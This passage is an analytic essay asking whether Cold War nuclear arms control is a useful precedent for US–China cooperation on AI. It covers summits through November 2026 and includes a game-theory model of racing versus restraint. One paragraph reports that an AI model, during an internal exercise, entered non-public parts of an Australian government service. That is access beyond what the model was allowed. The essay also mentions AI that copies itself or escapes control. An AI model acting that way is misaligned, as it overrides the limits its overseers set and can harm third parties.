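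Cooperation also required both governments to feel the danger themselves. Hiroshima had shown what the bomb could do, but it did not frighten Stalin into accepting foreign control. The Cuban Missile Crisis frightened the leaders of both countries in the same two weeks. Glenn Seaborg, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission at the time, traced the trust between Kennedy and Khrushchev to its peaceful end, according to the summary of his book *Kennedy, Khrushchev, and the test ban*.

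Cooperation was easier because governments owned the dangerous technology. Private companies built American missiles, but only to order, and they could not sell them elsewhere, so a president who agreed to a limit did not have to stop an industry from selling to its customers. Nuclear power was the exception, and negotiators took care to protect it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets countries develop civil reactors. It also lets members work on civil projects with countries that have not signed, and Washington was wary of cutting off help to important holdouts such as Brazil. Weapons limits that threatened few sales met little commercial opposition, although the armed forces and weapons laboratories resisted them strongly.

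### Scientists who shared a view of the problem

Scientists helped the two governments understand the danger in the same way. From 1957, American, Soviet and other scientists met privately at the Pugwash conferences. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces the ABM Treaty to an American "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts on a problem who share values, beliefs about its causes, and a policy they want to promote. These experts developed the theory that missile defences could make war more likely, persuaded their own government, and spread the idea to the Soviet Union.

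Jerome Wiesner, a White House science adviser, was one of these experts. He had directed the staff of a 1957 study of American defences, which convinced him that no defence could prevent enormous loss of life if Moscow kept matching American efforts. Soviet leaders took longer to accept this. When the Americans proposed limiting defences at a summit in 1967, Premier Alexei Kosygin was indignant because he thought defending one's people was plainly moral, but his government signed the ABM Treaty five years later.

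That change fits Adler's account, but it has another explanation. Cameron describes how, by 1970, Soviet negotiators were trying to limit American missile defences because the technology was so advanced. A government that expects to lose a race in defences has good reason to call them destabilising. The experts probably gave Soviet leaders a respectable argument for limits they had come to want anyway.

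Scientists also disagreed. Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, campaigned against the test ban, arguing that Moscow could secretly test underground. After the Geneva meeting, new American data suggested that the experts had underestimated how hard it was to tell explosions from earthquakes. The data later turned out to be wrong, but by then they had helped stall the talks. Shared science made agreements easier to design, but politicians still had to decide how much risk of cheating to accept.

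### Did agreements follow the rise and fall of ideological hostility?

| Years | Ideological hostility | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–57 | Very high, easing somewhat after Stalin's death in 1953 | Baruch Plan failed; no arms agreements |
| 1958–62 | High, with crises over Berlin and Cuba | Smallpox campaign began; pause in nuclear tests until 1961 |
| 1963–78 | Lower, despite the war in Vietnam | Hotline, Test Ban, Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1972 agreements |
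| 1979–84 | High again | Missile talks collapsed; hotline upgraded; naval meetings continued |
| 1985–91 | Falling fast | First treaties to cut nuclear arsenals |

Most of the agreements came when hostility was lower, which suggests that ideology was an obstacle. But fear after the Cuban missile crisis could have produced both the agreements and the calmer language. By O'Rourke's count, Washington started no new operations against established Soviet allies between 1963 and 1978, which may also have helped calm relations.

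The early 1980s are more informative, because hostility rose while the nuclear danger remained. In May 1983, two months after calling the Soviet Union an "evil empire", Reagan proposed improving the hotline. Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on missiles in Europe that November, but work on the hotline continued, and the two governments signed an agreement to improve it in July 1984. Hostility evidently stopped ambitious agreements more easily than small practical ones.

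Crises also interrupted talks, though doctrine was rarely the immediate cause. The Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May 1960, which ended hopes of a test-ban deal at that month's Paris summit. The 1961 Berlin crisis helped end the pause in nuclear testing. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 delayed the start of missile talks by more than a year. The invasion looks the most ideological of these events, since Moscow defended it in Marxist terms, but Kramer (1999), in *Ideology and the Cold War*, found from Soviet leadership records that Brezhnev and his colleagues worried as much about losing a military ally as about ideology.

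### Fear that outweighed ideology

Archival research gives some support to the idea that ideological enemies cooperated only once they were frightened enough. *The Nuclear Revolution, Social Dissent, and the Evolution of Détente* (Wenger and Suri, 2000) draws on American and European archives and finds that the crises of 1958 to 1962 led policymakers on both sides to look for common interests. Wenger and Suri write that the possibility of global suicide had a "surprisingly liberating effect", because it was hard to oppose trying something new when the world was close to destruction. They add that change was much easier to imagine than to carry out.

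However, ideology was not the only obstacle to cooperation. Wenger and Suri trace Khrushchev's threats over Berlin and Cuba to both American nuclear superiority and the German question. His doctrine of "peaceful coexistence" also let Soviet officials defend agreements with capitalist governments as sound Marxism.

Ideology hindered cooperation most clearly over inspections. The Soviet state depended on secrecy and treated foreign visitors as likely spies. Khrushchev, annoyed after talks failed, told the British ambassador that Western scientists wanted inspections so that they could "introduce spies into USSR". His suspicion had some basis, because Eisenhower valued inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society. A comprehensive test ban failed over this issue, and the superpowers didn't accept inspections of each other's missile bases until the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles,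 when Gorbachev was already making the country more open. Part of the change may have been economic, since Gorbachev badly needed to spend less on weapons, but greater openness also allowed the Soviet Union to sign agreements that it could not have signed under Khrushchev.

In Kramer's summary, the historian John Lewis Gaddis and others hold that the Cold War ended only when Soviet ideology lost its hostility. If they are right, ideology kept the rivalry going, but it did not necessarily prevent limited agreements in the meantime. Kramer doubts that even complete access to the archives would settle the dispute, because leaders do not always write down their real motives.

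### Agreements between two dominant powers

Other historians find that ideology made little difference to the agreements. Cameron explains them mainly by the two superpowers' shared interest, despite their opposing ideologies, in limiting challenges to their dominance from West Germany, new nuclear powers or restless allies. According to India's World, Trachtenberg has since argued more broadly in *The Rules-Based International Order* (2025) that the long peace came more from strategic accommodation between great powers than from liberal rules and institutions.

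Soviet policy towards China in 1963 is strong evidence for this view, because Moscow sided with the United States, its main ideological enemy, against the largest other Communist country. On 14 July, the day before the final test-ban talks opened in Moscow, the Soviet party published an open letter setting out its side of the quarrel with Beijing. American officials hoped the ban would put pressure on China's weapons programme, and their chief negotiator, Averell Harriman, thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate Beijing for refusing to sign. When the Chinese government attacked the treaty, the Soviet Government's *A Reply to Peking* (1963) accused it of slander.

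Sergey Radchenko, in *To Run the World*, a history based on Russian and Chinese archives, thinks Soviet leaders cared more about recognition as a great power than about doctrine. According to The Cipher Brief, he calls Marxism-Leninism an "ill-fitting cloth" for explaining what they did. In the New Statesman's (2024) summary of his argument, Brezhnev wanted Washington to accept him as a partner in nuclear arms control even while he challenged it in former colonies. Brezhnev wanted this enough to receive Nixon at the Moscow summit in May 1972, even though Nixon had mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Communist ally that Soviet ships were supplying, two weeks earlier.

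Recognition and ideology partly overlapped, though. Soviet leaders also wanted to be recognised as the leaders of world revolution, and cooperation with Washington made this harder. The test ban deepened the split with China and gave Mao more reason to call Khrushchev a traitor to the cause. An endorsement printed in Radchenko's book criticises American policymakers for hoping détente would lead to restraint elsewhere and for underestimating Moscow's need to keep the loyalty of revolutionary movements. Ideology made agreements harder for Soviet leaders, but by 1963 they were willing to make them anyway.

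### Could open enmity have helped?

A clear enemy might make cooperation easier by making the danger impossible to ignore. The best archival support for this idea is Trachtenberg's work on Berlin. Moscow's pressure on the city partly signaled how much it feared a nuclear West Germany, and American leaders understood the signal. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, thought Moscow might treat a West German bomb as a reason for war. Hostility helped each side learn what the other would fight over. Goldstein thinks the United States and China had not yet learned this about each other in 2013. But Washington's lesson was about Germany and security, and two rivals with the same ideology could have learned it the same way.

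Enmity may also have led to better-designed agreements. Neither side trusted the other on missiles, so both insisted on limits they could check with satellites. American officials cared less about biological weapons. During a period of unusually good relations, they accepted a treaty on those weapons with no inspections, and Moscow broke it. One treaty is weak evidence, especially since biological weapons are much harder to detect than missile silos.

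Gaddis, who called the post-war decades without a great-power war the "long peace", thought it was largely unplanned. In a passage that Foreign Affairs quotes, he writes that the post-war nations "lucked into" a system that kept the peace. Enmity helped Kennedy and Khrushchev see the danger only by bringing them close to war. On the worst day of the Cuban crisis, Soviet officers on the island, acting without permission from Moscow, shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed its pilot.

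## What have the United States and China agreed on AI so far?

Between May 2024 and November 2026, American and Chinese leaders agreed to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, to hold talks about AI, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. They have not agreed to limit what their companies build. Each government publishes its own account of every meeting, and some commitments appear in only one government's account.

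| Meeting | What both sides report | What only one side reports |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials discussed AI risks and governance | Washington raised Chinese misuse of AI; Beijing objected to US restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing important |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The governments would open a dialogue on AI | Nothing important |
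| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents | Washington: the leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | General interest in cooperating on AI | Washington: humans must be involved in major military decisions |

### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024, but issued no joint statement. The White House said its delegation had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and China's foreign ministry said its delegation had protested against American restrictions. The two governments held no second round while Joe Biden was president.

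Biden and Xi agreed on something more definite in Lima that November. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection by researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls this a clear red line. The commitment is narrow, since it rules out letting a machine order a launch but still allows AI to interpret radar signals or recommend targets to the person who decides. Sun Chenghao, one of the Tsinghua researchers, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He wants the two governments to go through a nuclear decision step by step and work out where AI would be too dangerous. Neither government has announced any way to check the other's systems.

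Official contact on AI stalled after Trump returned to office in January 2025. On his first day he revoked Biden's main order on AI safety. That September his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to Yaqi Li's *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026). China endorsed multilateral oversight, and Xi soon proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, Xi named AI as a subject they could work on together, along with telecom fraud and infectious disease, according to Fortune (2025). Li thought a bilateral framework might not appear during Trump's presidency.

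Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026. Scholars in both countries describe the agreement similarly. Relations were unfriendly at the time. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists American sanctions on Chinese companies and a memo in which Kratsios accused Chinese entities of stealing frontier AI on an "industrial scale". The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concludes that the summit produced few major new deals of any kind.

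### The incident channel

The dialogue began in New York on 20 September 2026 as part of a round of trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, also led the AI discussion, according to 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report about trade, mentions AI in one sentence at the end. This arrangement gives AI the attention of two powerful officials who meet often, but it also makes AI part of the same talks as tariffs.

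After Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, each government published a text announcing a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions side by side. They match almost word for word, but the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". The White House also said the next exchange would take place "by" November, while the State Council said "in" November. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, agrees with the State Council's version.

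The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but Chinese officials kept saying "AI". The choice of word matters little, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution when only one government reports an agreement. CBS News also reports that both governments promised faster work on military crisis communications, and that analysts saw no major breakthrough but valued the new working groups. Within days, Chinese spokespeople called the dialogue an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026) and said Beijing was willing to continue it (Beijing Review, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

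Neither government has said publicly who will staff the incident channel, what counts as an incident, or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The 1963 US–Soviet hotline agreement specified the equipment and the route of the cables. EconoTimes cites an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in which Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

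A recent case shows how that might happen. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes health statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's computers instead, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether it was an accident or American espionage. A warning from Washington would have helped only if OpenAI had noticed the intrusion quickly and told the US government, and if Beijing had believed the warning.

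The two sides' plans for the November round overlapped on this point. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the United States expected to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted a direct channel for serious incidents. A Chinese state-media account, Yuyuan Tantian, set out three likely subjects in 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*:

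- a common way of classifying and grading AI risks, including a definition of a "major" one
- rules on which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what happens to a side that does not comply
- a larger role in AI governance for China and for other countries

A person close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that they had left the specifics for November because time was short. The second item goes further than what Bessent described, since a channel with deadlines and penalties would be close to a binding agreement. But the account does not represent the foreign ministry or the negotiators, and China's official summary of the September agreement includes none of these plans.

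It is unclear whether the November round took place. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would discuss AI in Shenzhen, including an emergency line and the danger of AI agents that escape control, according to 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). By 17 November the governments had not announced a separate date. A week later, after the leaders had met, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the round as scheduled for November. Officials may have counted their conversations around the summit as the promised exchange, held the round without publicity, or not held it in November.

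Abiri argues that a warning system works only after something has gone wrong, so the governments should next discuss what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent is also interested in pre-release testing, though exchanging test methods does not oblige anyone to use them.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He called the agreement one of the trip's main achievements (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

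If both governments mean it, this would be a large step, because it would extend the 2024 principle from nuclear weapons to other military force. Sun had proposed something similar five months earlier, but only for weapons with high deterrent value and only after experts had decided which ones to include. In a single interview, Bessent described the scope first as "any" military decision, then as "major military actions", and finally as the launch of a "major military operation". If only the launch requires a human, a commander could order an attack and leave a swarm of drones to choose every target.

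The official Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention an agreement on military decisions. Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to strengthen coordination on AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", and that Trump had named "super intelligence", along with farm products and energy, as an area for more cooperation. Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's claim, but Xi had used almost the same phrase in Washington in September, before the agreement that Bessent describes. Both governments put the nuclear principle in writing in 2024, but Beijing has not yet done the same for this agreement, so the evidence for it is an American report of a conversation.

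On the same day, Trump and Xi signed up to a "Declaration toward Peace" with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin. The three said that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists the declaration's other subjects as fuel supplies, reform of the United Nations and the reach of international courts. AI is not among them, although they could easily have repeated the 2024 principle and brought Russia into it.

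Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade will probably take up much of the meeting. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they have yet to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and that their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

### Unofficial talks and "AI safety in parallel"

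Scientists and former officials kept talking while the governments did not. Diplomats call these unofficial meetings Track II. The Brookings Institution in Washington and a security centre at Tsinghua University have run one series since October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026. Private foundations pay for it. In 2024 the two institutions published a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side, and they updated it in January 2026. Negotiators could use the glossary when they have to define a reportable incident.

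The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. At their Beijing session in March 2024, participants from both countries agreed on five "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, including copying themselves without human approval and helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. A session in Shanghai in July 2025 dealt with AI systems that deceive people.

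Li thinks these meetings rarely influence policy, for different reasons in each country. In Washington, the people who attend them and the people who brief Congress on AI belong to largely separate circles. In China, the institutions are closer to the state, which gives their researchers more influence at home but makes foreigners wonder whether they are hearing independent views. The American experts who promoted the theory behind the ABM Treaty had less trouble influencing policy, since some advised the White House directly. The 2026 agreements resemble what Track II participants had recommended, but this is weak evidence that the meetings influenced them, because almost any modest agreement on AI risk would resemble those recommendations.

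Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, makes the most developed case for modest aims in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". He thinks binding agreements are probably impossible for now. He expects each government to regulate AI for its own reasons, whatever the other does, and the most important decisions to be domestic, but he argues that each can still help the other regulate better. American researchers have more experience of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. Chinese regulators have four years' experience of registering and testing models, and Sheehan thinks they did this without slowing innovation dramatically.

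Sheehan also expects talks to reduce the fear that drives a race, because leaders who know nothing of a rival's precautions will assume there are none. A Chinese official's assurance that Beijing takes a risk "very seriously" proves little, but American experts who question the official for a day can tell whether anyone in Beijing has thought hard about the risk. Sheehan calls this confidence in the other side's understanding, not in its intentions.

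One objection is that a test for a dangerous ability can teach people how to build it. Sheehan accepts this danger and proposes a rough rule of sharing methods that add much more safety than capability. Under that rule, a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. Nobody can yet measure safety that precisely, so officials would be arguing over guesses. A harder objection is that self-interest may not be enough to make governments cautious. A government can understand a risk perfectly and still take it if it thinks falling behind would be worse, and it may learn from the talks that its rival is taking even fewer precautions. Sheehan concedes that his approach might not be enough and that both countries would then have to adapt quickly.

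He insists that Washington should not loosen chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. He thinks a government that regulates AI only as a concession to foreigners will do it badly, and that the Americans should walk away if that is all Beijing offers. He wrote this in July, two months before the two governments put their trade negotiators in charge of the AI dialogue.

### Did less talk of values make agreement easier?

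The White House had dropped most of its language about democracy by the time the AI talks resumed, but the timing is only weak evidence that the two are connected. Biden stressed the contest between democracy and autocracy, yet the Geneva talks and the nuclear statement both happened while he was president. Trump's officials played down values in December 2025 but did not agree to AI talks until the following May. Before that, they had opposed international AI governance for reasons unrelated to China's political system. The milder language may still have helped by making it politically easier to meet Xi.

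The remaining disputes over AI are mostly about power rather than how China is governed. In September 2026 Trump said "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). During Xi's visit he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. A spying scandal at Nvidia, which Beijing called a smear, may have affected the timing. Bessent said that the military agreement would survive the competition, and that American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

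In practice, Xi's call for human control differs less from Trump's position than it sounds. Xi proposed no limits on Chinese models in the two speeches that reporters quoted, and Bessent also says that humans should stay in command. The clearest difference is over who should make the rules. Xi wants a world organisation, which the Trump administration rejects. This disagreement is partly ideological, since Americans suspicious of regulation and Chinese officials who favour state control start from different assumptions. Each position also suits its country's interests, because the leader in a technology has more to lose from global rules than a country trying to catch up.

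Beijing broke off military dialogues over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, but it let the leaders' meeting go ahead three days after the Commerce Department's new chip limits, and Xi still spoke of working together on AI. Chinese leaders evidently wanted the wider relationship to continue. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) suggests this was because Beijing was trying to extend the trade truce and head off further tariffs and export controls. If so, Beijing may value AI talks partly as a sign of good relations, whatever they achieve on safety.

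Fear of the technology is another possible cause. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua warned before the Beijing summit that AI was making sophisticated cyberattacks easier, and that a government might take one for deliberate escalation. Bessent complained in November that attackers were using Chinese models. Public alarm was also growing. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown, Sam Altman said OpenAI would also hold back, and OpenAI asked governments to set up secure channels for sharing threats. Fear is a more likely cause of the incident channel than of the dialogue, which Trump and Xi had already agreed to in May. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because they value AI so highly for competition.

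The two leaders' personal diplomacy probably mattered too. They met three times in six months, and in Shenzhen Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge, according to Ng. Their relationship is a fragile basis for managing AI, because Trump's term ends in January 2029 and nothing they have agreed on AI is in a treaty.

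## Is the Cold War a stronger or weaker precedent for AI because of these differences?

The Cold War agreements show that hostile governments can work together against a shared danger. The milder ideology of the US–China rivalry makes this precedent somewhat stronger for AI, but probably by less than people expect. Fear of falling behind was often as large an obstacle as ideology, and governments have more reason for that fear with AI than they did with most nuclear agreements.

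### The argument from the harder case

Three days before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any human. He argued in *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* that Reagan and Gorbachev had negotiated arms control at the height of the Cold War, and that Trump and Xi should do no less on AI. In a 2025 speech in Shanghai, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, compared cooperation on AI to US–Soviet work on non-proliferation, according to News Sniffer's *'Godfather of AI' warns governments to collaborate before it's too late*. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* cites the 1972 Moscow summit as a similar precedent. Chinese scholars cite the Cold War precedent too. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that the US–Soviet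 hotline and arms agreements show how rivals can manage shared risks, and that Washington and Beijing should start with small practical steps.

Most of these writers make a modest claim, that rivals can cooperate because rivals have done so before. Comparing the ideologies turns it into an a fortiori argument, which reasons from a harder case to an easier one:

1. The United States and the Soviet Union were ideological enemies, and they still agreed on ways to lower the risk of nuclear war.
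2. Ideological hostility was the main obstacle to those agreements.
3. The United States and China are less hostile ideologically.
4. The danger from AI is similar enough to the danger from nuclear weapons for the same kinds of agreement to work.
5. Therefore, the United States and China should find it easier to agree on AI than the United States and the Soviet Union found it to agree on nuclear weapons.

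Ideological enemies did cooperate, but Sanders's example of Reagan and Gorbachev is weak because hostility was already falling fast when they signed their first treaty in 1987. The 1963 test ban and the 1984 agreement to improve the hotline are better examples.

Ideological hostility is also milder now, for the most part. China has no equivalent of the Cominform, and the White House has said since 2025 that it does not want to impose democracy on others. But a later president could reverse that policy, and China's Communist Party fears Western ideas at home about as much as Soviet leaders did.

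### Was ideology the main obstacle?

The claim that ideology was the main obstacle is the weakest part of the argument. Soviet leaders refused inspectors partly because their doctrine taught them to see foreigners as spies, but also because they had weaknesses to hide, as any government with the smaller arsenal would.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, argues that the main impediment to arms control is monitoring, which has to reveal enough to prove that a country is complying but not so much that it threatens the country's security. Two democracies or two Communist states could face this problem. If Coe and Vaynman are right, milder ideology helps mainly by making governments less secretive or less ready to assume the worst.

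AI adds a further obstacle, because both governments expect it to make them richer and stronger. A missile in its silo earns nothing, and giving it up can save money, but limiting AI could mean giving up economic growth, scientific discoveries and military advantages.

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing worries more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists or criminals using dangerous models. Trump's remark that whoever wins with AI wins suggests a similar priority in Washington. Neither government would stop worrying about falling behind if the other changed its ideology.

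Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison write in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) that no great power has ever given up developing a new technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. The nearest exception is the treaty limiting missile defences, but both superpowers kept researching them. Kissinger and Allison still think the nuclear era offers the best guidance. They reject proposals to halt AI or put it under a world authority, comparing them to the failed plans of the 1940s, and recommend direct talks between the American and Chinese leaders.

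### Nuclear talks with China as a check

Washington has tried to negotiate about nuclear weapons with both Moscow and Beijing, but the talks with Beijing have achieved much less. If ideology were the main obstacle, they should have achieved more. Within ten years of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had limited their nuclear tests, missile defences and missile launchers. The United States and China have never made a bilateral agreement limiting their nuclear weapons. They do have a 1998 agreement on a leaders' hotline, 2014 rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, and the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear decisions.

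The United States and China last met formally on nuclear arms control in November 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China declined to continue, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. In October 2026 China called the American demand that it join disarmament talks unrealistic, the Russian newspaper *Vedomosti* reported. A month later, in Shenzhen, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, points out in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the three governments have held such a dialogue with Britain and France since 2010, without tangible results on arms control.

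Beijing's reasons for refusing a nuclear treaty with the United States and Russia mostly concern power. Those two countries own about 86 percent of the world's nuclear warheads, according to Al Jazeera's *Why is China resisting a nuclear treaty with the US and Russia?* (2026). *How to manage and de-risk an emerging Cold War II with China* (Daly and Litwak, 2024) reports Beijing's position that strategic talks make no sense without parity.

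*China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by the nuclear policy expert Tong Zhao, adds that Beijing sees its nuclear build-up as stabilising. Chinese leaders believe a larger arsenal will make Washington treat them as equals and stop challenging their core interests. By American estimates, they have nearly tripled their stockpile since 2019, and they take Trump's greater caution over Taiwan as evidence that the build-up is working.

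Trump told Fox News on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that China had offered to stop building nuclear weapons if he cut 2,000 American ones, the Arms Control Association reports. That is more than the 1,550 deployed strategic warheads that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed each country before it expired in February 2026. Xi's published remarks that day left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. This may be a sign of flexibility, but a single omission is weak evidence.

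Comparing China with the Soviet Union does not isolate the effect of ideology, because their nuclear arsenals also differed. China's was small for decades, and neither Beijing nor Washington felt much need to limit it. The Soviet Union also put off serious talks on missiles until it had nearly caught up, so China may be at an earlier stage of the same process. But that explanation also makes relative power more important than ideology.

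Nuclear arms control also now has to satisfy three major powers. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) expresses doubt that Cold War arms control can be adapted to three nuclear peers. AI is simpler in this respect, because two countries are far ahead of the rest.

Washington and Beijing have made more progress on AI than on nuclear weapons, since they now have a dialogue and have agreed to a channel for incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes these as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other. She does not count them as arms control because they do not restrain either country's AI and include no verification or enforcement. The two countries have not agreed to limit what either may build in AI or in nuclear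 weapons.

### A worked example

A simple game shows how ideology and the size of the prize can affect a government's choice. Suppose two governments must each decide whether to restrain their AI development or race ahead, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the value of each outcome to the government that is choosing, using numbers invented for illustration.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
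|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3 | L (left behind) |
| **Race** | W (races alone) | 1 |

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argued in Lawfare in 2025 that if both countries obtained transformative AI at the same time, the balance of power would hold and the risk of conflict would fall. They gave this as a reason for preferring mutual restraint to mutual racing.

Let p be the chance, in one government's estimate, that its rival will restrain itself. Restraint is then worth 3p + L(1 − p) on average, and racing is worth Wp + (1 − p). Restraint is at least as good as racing when p(3 − W) ≥ (1 − p)(1 − L). If W is below 3 and L is below 1, this becomes:

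p ≥ (1 − L) / ((3 − W) + (1 − L))

| Situation | W | L | Chance of rival's restraint needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Less fear of the rival's victory | 2 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| Greater fear of the rival's victory | 2 | −2 | 3/4 |
| Bigger prize | 3.5 | 0 | No chance is high enough |
| Bigger prize, but racing alone risks losing control of AI, at an expected cost of 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 1/2 |

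Ideology mainly affects L. A government that expects its rival to impose an alien system on the world will dread losing, so it will need to be surer of the rival's restraint before it holds back. The a fortiori argument is partly sound, because milder ideology makes losing less frightening and a government can then reasonably hold back with less trust in its rival.

But a large enough prize can cancel the benefit. When W is 3.5, a government does better by racing whether its rival restrains itself (3.5 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of L). Raising L from 0 to 0.5 doesn't change either comparison, so two governments with identical ideologies would still race.

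Fear of losing control can restore the case for restraint by making victory worth less. If an AI that escaped control would harm both countries, a government would also have to subtract 1.5 from both outcomes in which its rival races. The required chance would stay at 1/2 as long as a second racer did not make the accident more likely, because a government whose rival was racing would face the same danger whatever it chose.

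But both governments have to believe in the danger. If only one does, the other still values winning at 3.5 and will race. The cautious government can predict this, so it has no reason to hold back alone.

The example also assumes that the governments choose only once. If they chose again every year and could see what the other had done, a racer would gain 0.5 in the first year and then lose 2 in each later year that its rival raced in response. Restraint could then make sense even with the bigger prize. This reasoning would fail if racing were easy to hide, or if the first winner's lead were permanent and left no later rounds. Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, raises the second possibility in *Proving the Negative* (2026). He warns that a race for a lasting monopoly may offer no basis for restraint comparable to the parity and mutual vulnerability behind some nuclear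 agreements.

### Which Cold War conditions does AI meet?

| Condition | US–Soviet agreements | US–China AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Both leaderships have felt the danger | Yes, after Cuba | Partly: alarming incidents, but no shared crisis |
| Mutual vulnerability | Yes | Disputed |
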